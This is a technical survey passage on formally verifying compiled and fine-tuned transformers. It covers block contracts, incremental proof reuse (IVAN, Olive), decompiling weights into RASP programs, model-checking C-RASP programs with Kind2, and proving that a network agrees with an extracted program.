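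Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose linking the blocks of a language model much as contracts link modules. Each block consists of an attention layer and an MLP layer, and gets a box of allowed inputs, which is a range for each coordinate. A verifier then tries to prove that allowed inputs always produce outputs inside the next block's box. If the proof fails, the tester can use more computation to get a tighter bound, enlarge the next box or retrain the block.

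The plan doesn't work for a whole model yet because bounds that pass through attention layers often become too loose to be useful. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff have so far certified layers one at a time. For each layer of GPT-2, they bounded the difference between the layer's activations and the output of a more interpretable stand-in network. They built each layer's set of activations from sample inputs, so the certificates don't cover every activation that earlier layers could produce.

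Training can make verification easier. Including the certified error in the training of the stand-in for layer 6 reduced the bound by about 90%. A similar penalty on a compiled model's interference and score gaps might help keep its contracts provable during fine-tuning, but that experiment did not test this.

### Reusing a proof after the weights change

Other research speeds up the second proof by reusing work from the first. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, did this for quantized or pruned networks and made verification up to 4.1 times faster.

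A later tool, IVAN, which Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, developed, reuses the way a proof splits into cases. Verifiers for ReLU networks often work as follows:

1. Compute a cautious lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive.
2. If the bound is too low, pick a ReLU neuron and consider separately the case where its input is negative and the case where it isn't.
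3. Repeat for each case until every bound is high enough or an actual counterexample turns up.

IVAN starts the new proof from the old case splits, except those that helped little, and recomputes all the bounds with the new weights. In a toy network with four ReLU neurons, a proof from scratch needed nine bound calculations, while IVAN needed three. Because IVAN reuses none of the old bounds, a large change in the weights can make it slow but can't make it accept a false claim. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

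Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old case splits are sufficient if only the last layer changes and the change is small. Let $L$ be the lower bound from the old proof, $\eta_{\max}$ the greatest possible length of the last layer's input vector, and $C$ the vector of output coefficients in the property. The change $\mathcal{E}$ in the weights is small enough if its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) satisfies

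$$\lVert \mathcal{E} \rVert_F \le \frac{|L|}{\lVert C \rVert\,\eta_{\max}} .$$

With $L = 0.5$, $\lVert C \rVert = 1$ and inputs of length up to 2, the limit is 0.25. This is another margin condition, because a change of that size can lower the proved quantity by at most 0.5. Fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too, and then the theorem doesn't apply, although IVAN can still run.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Olive in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. Olive is clearly faster than earlier methods when the property is false and about as fast as IVAN when it is true, so it could suit retrained modules, whose old contracts will often be false. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers repeated queries about one fixed network, such as a series of contract checks after training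 has finished.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that naively reusing proof templates can slow verification down. Their tool skips templates that are unlikely to help, and was on average 1.3 times as fast as an existing method.

Ugare and colleagues tested their 2022 and 2023 tools on fully connected and convolutional networks, not on transformers. The MLP layers of a compiled transformer are small, fully connected ReLU networks, so a tester could try IVAN on the layers' contracts without changing the method. The attention heads would still need separate bounds on their score gaps, and the tester would have to combine both sets of results by hand.

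## Recovering a new program when the old modules are gone

If training has replaced the planted algorithm, there are no contracts left to repair, but a tester can still try to find out what program the network runs now. This requires extracting a program from the weights, proving it correct, and proving that the network always agrees with it. Tools exist for extracting and verifying small programs, but the proof of agreement is usually missing. When only a few programs are plausible, comparing the network with known implementations, as Congruity does, may be quicker.

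### Decompiling weights that a compiler wrote

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to compile about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines into transformers, then trained another transformer to reconstruct each program from the compiled weight matrices. They tested it on 1,000 new programs, both with the correct earlier code supplied at each step and with its own earlier output supplied instead.

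| Result | Correct earlier code supplied | Own earlier output only |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same input-output behaviour | 41% | 73% |

The right-hand column matters in practice because nobody has the correct code when decompiling an unknown network. In 18% of those cases, the decompiler wrote a program that compiled but behaved differently from the original, with no sign of the error in the output.

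Many of the inexact programs were harmless variants. One original took the absolute value of a count, while the decompiled version replaced negative numbers with zero, which makes no difference because counts are never negative.

Unmodified compiled weights are an easy case for decompilation because they have many zeros and regular patterns. Even so, the decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest trying compressed Tracr models next, but they did not test any.

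### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use algebra instead of a learned decompiler to rewrite the network in D-RASP. In this version of RASP, the aggregate operation uses softmax weights, as real attention heads do.

At the start, the vector at position $i$ is $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are one-hot codes for the token and position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four terms. With $Q$ and $K$ as the head's query and key matrices, the term that compares tokens with tokens is

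$$t_i^{\top}\,(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_j .$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per token, so a person can read which tokens attend to which. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves this matrix unchanged, so a person can still read it when a variable has only moved within the stream.

Applying this to every path through the network gives a program that computes exactly the same function as the network, if layer normalization can be replaced by a linear operation. Tracr's models have no layer normalization, so the rewriting should be exact for them even after fine-tuning. The definition of aggregate would need a small change, because D-RASP heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, while a program like sort_unique compares numbers across the whole string.

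The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20, 200 and so on. The program for a one-layer model has 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer model has 16,201,616. By the same formula, the program for Jain and colleagues' counter, which has three blocks with one head each, would start at 1,348 lines.

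Huang and colleagues therefore prune before writing out the full program:

1. Put a trainable gate on each connection between heads and MLP layers. A closed gate replaces whatever the connection carries with a learned constant.
2. Train the gates to keep the outputs close to the original model's, with a penalty for each open gate.
3. Repeat this for the individual paths through the surviving parts, then for the separate terms in each attention score.
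4. Replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple named operations, such as "same token" or "previous position", wherever the outputs allow it.

Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of random test inputs. A match requires agreement at every position included in the model's training loss. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, both the 56-line program and the one with 16 million lines shrank to the same three lines. These lines average the token codes, use the averages as output scores, and turn the scores into a prediction.

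### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. Their method's success at decompiling a model depended largely on whether the model stayed accurate on the longer strings. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, some models stayed accurate, and the method could decompile them. No model stayed accurate on parity, addition or copying strings with repeated symbols, and decompilation failed on all three.

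The pattern was weaker for formal languages, where the model had to predict which symbols could come next. Fourteen of the 17 models generalized to longer strings, but only nine of those could be decompiled. The other five relied on layer normalization in a way that a linear operation couldn't reproduce, an obstacle that compiled models don't have.

The random seed mattered too. Across eight tasks with ten seeds each, decompilation worked for 56 of the 80 models, but for only one of the ten models on one counting task. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, all ten models decompiled to the same program, although pruning had left them with seven different sets of connections. The program therefore doesn't show which head carries out which step, so anyone writing new contracts also needs the pruned network.

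A compiled model has a maximum input length, so a tester may not care about longer strings. Huang and colleagues relaxed the goal in this way for six models that were accurate only at the training lengths. They could decompile three of them when the program had to match the model only on strings of up to 50 tokens.

These results suggest that decompilation may often fail where a tester needs it most. The max identifier that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at the highest learning rate may be an example, because it failed on most strings with unfamiliar spacing between letters. Unfamiliar spacing is a different test from unfamiliar length, but a network that fails it may not contain a short general program to extract. Huang and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so nobody yet knows how the method would perform on a fine-tuned compiled model.

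### Proving facts about the program

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each computing a number or a true-or-false value at every position in the input string. To check that brackets balance, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks a violation wherever there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the final counts are equal.

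Jiang and colleagues translate these rules into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is a stream of values. The number of positions so far where a condition $\varphi$ holds becomes

$$C_t = C_{t-1} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \varphi \text{ holds at } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kind2, an existing model checker for Lustre, then tries to prove that a property holds at every step of every possible stream. A successful proof covers strings of every length. The properties are:

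- inclusion, meaning that one program accepts only strings that another accepts;
- equivalence, meaning that two programs accept the same strings;
- universality, meaning that a program accepts every string.

If a property is false, Kind2 can return a string that shows why.

The programs that Jiang and colleagues print have between two and 20 rules. In one experiment, they searched for smaller programs equivalent to a given one, adding each counterexample from Kind2 to the search. This worked within 300 seconds for 15 of 18 languages, and verification took 10 to 91 seconds. In another experiment, they learned programs from labelled examples and required each program to accept only strings allowed by a partial specification. This worked for 11 of the 18 languages. Where one round was enough, the check took 8 to 18 seconds.

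No algorithm can settle every question about C-RASP programs, so some checks may never finish. A proof also depends on the right specification. Jiang and colleagues describe their majority language as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the printed program tests whether the number of a's is *at most* the number of b's, so it would reject the string "a", which is in the language. A valid proof of equivalence to that program would therefore establish the wrong property.

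Jiang and colleagues find their programs by searching for rules that fit examples, not by reading a network's weights. A theorem by Huang and colleagues may connect the two approaches. It shows that D-RASP programs compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs if the D-RASP programs don't use positions, round their values to a fixed precision, and have only $-\infty$ or logarithms of positive fractions in their attention and output matrices. The condition uses logarithms because softmax exponentiates its inputs. A score of $\log 3$ gives a token three times the weight of a score of 0, so comparing two averages reduces to comparing whole-number multiples of counts.

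The program for the most frequent letter fits this form well. With three letters, ignoring ties, the answer is a if neither b nor c occurs more often than a. Most extracted programs would need more work, because only 34% of their select operations and 19% of their MLP operations had simple named replacements, and rounding the other matrices to suitable values would change the program. Neither paper goes all the way from a network's weights to a proof in Kind2.

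### Why a proved program is not a proved network

Suppose Kind2 proves that an extracted program gives the right answer on every input, and the network matches the program on 90% of random inputs. The network is then right on those 90%, but a tester could have found the same figure by comparing the network directly with the specification. The program may explain how the network works, but it adds no guarantee about the network until someone proves that the two agree on every input.

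*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an example of an error that a test sample can miss. It covers Transformer Programs, which are restricted transformers designed to be converted to Python after training. One model, which had to label each symbol with the number of times it occurred, scored 100% on its test sample. But when given seven copies of the symbol 4, it counted seven correctly and answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven and the model had no label for it.

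Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 strings of one to seven symbols from a six-symbol alphabet. It got 42 wrong. A test on 10,000 strings drawn uniformly at random from these strings would have a 29% chance of missing all 42. Five new models trained with more examples of large counts got every string right.

Even when a network is built for extraction, the extracted program can behave differently from the network. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from an addition model partway through training, before the model's internal choices had become discrete. The model scored 90.50%, but the program got 14.16% of the answers right.

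### Closing the gap on a bounded set of inputs

The simplest remedy is to run the network and the program on every input. For the most frequent letter with three letters and strings of one to ten, the number of inputs is

$$3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{10} = \frac{3^{11}-3}{2} = 88{,}572 .$$

A laptop can do that easily. Running every string of up to 20 letters would take about 5.2 billion runs. The longest strings in Huang and colleagues' tests had 150 letters, and running every string up to that length would take more than $10^{71}$ runs.

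The extracted program's answer depends only on how many times each letter occurs, which suggests a shortcut of checking only the 285 possible combinations of counts for strings of up to ten letters. This is enough only if an analysis of the network's own weights proves that letter order can't affect the network's answer. The fact that the program ignores order doesn't prove this.

For longer strings, a tester can bound the effect of what pruning removed. If the removed parts can change each output score by at most $\delta$, and the program's top score always leads the next by more than $2\delta$, the network and the program must choose the same answer. Suppose each letter's score is its share of the string multiplied by a constant $s$. When a string of up to ten letters has a single most common letter, that letter's score leads by at least $s/10$. To guarantee the same answer, $\delta$ must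 therefore be below $s/20$, or below $s/300$ for strings of up to 150 letters.

The exact rewriting helps because it lists every term that pruning removes. But Huang and colleagues train the replacement constants to preserve the outputs as well as possible, while a proof must use worst-case replacements, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". The resulting bound can be too loose to use, as with the error bounds for contracts.

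Running every input proves agreement only for the arithmetic used, because different hardware may add numbers in a different order and so round differently. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the order can't matter. Roughly, if all the weights and inputs are multiples of small binary fractions and no sum of absolute terms exceeds $2^{24}$ of the resulting units, 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors. A compiled MLP layer with small whole-number weights could meet this condition. Fine-tuned weights usually won't, and the condition doesn't cover softmax, so a tester would have to show that the leads are larger than any rounding error.

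### Networks with both links proved

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) proved both links for small non-transformer networks that learned family relationships and properties of graphs. They extracted each formula by calculating with intervals that contain every value the network could produce. In one network, the output was between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one, so its sign always gives the right answer, however many people the data contain. They separately proved that each extracted formula was equivalent to its specification.

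This succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. For the "sister" relation, six of ten networks made no errors on the validation and test data, but only one could be proved correct. These networks reset their internal values to exactly 1 or −1 after each step, which an averaging attention head can't do. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

Another option is to build the program into the network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads in a model the size of GPT-2 small with short programs and trained only the weights that carry their results. A solver proved that a circuit with three connections chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. All the checks together took about 67 seconds. The proof applies to the circuit in the rebuilt model, not to the original network. In smaller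 models, Somani found that ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the installed programs.

### When a new program is worth the cost

If the old program still describes the network, repairing the old proof usually takes less work than extracting a new program. For a compressed frac_prevs model, the repair takes one pass over a short list of vectors and attention scores. Extraction adds three rounds of pruning, each with up to 5,000 training steps, and Huang and colleagues repeat these rounds with different penalties to balance program length against accuracy. Verifying the new program may take only seconds or minutes, but bounding the effect of the removed parts requires the same kind of calculation as the repair.

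If swap tests show that only one module has changed its algorithm, a tester may need to extract a program and write a new contract for just that module, rather than decompile the whole network. For an MLP layer with few possible inputs, extracting the program could be as simple as running the layer on every input and recording the outputs in a table. The other modules could keep their contracts if their links to the changed module still hold.
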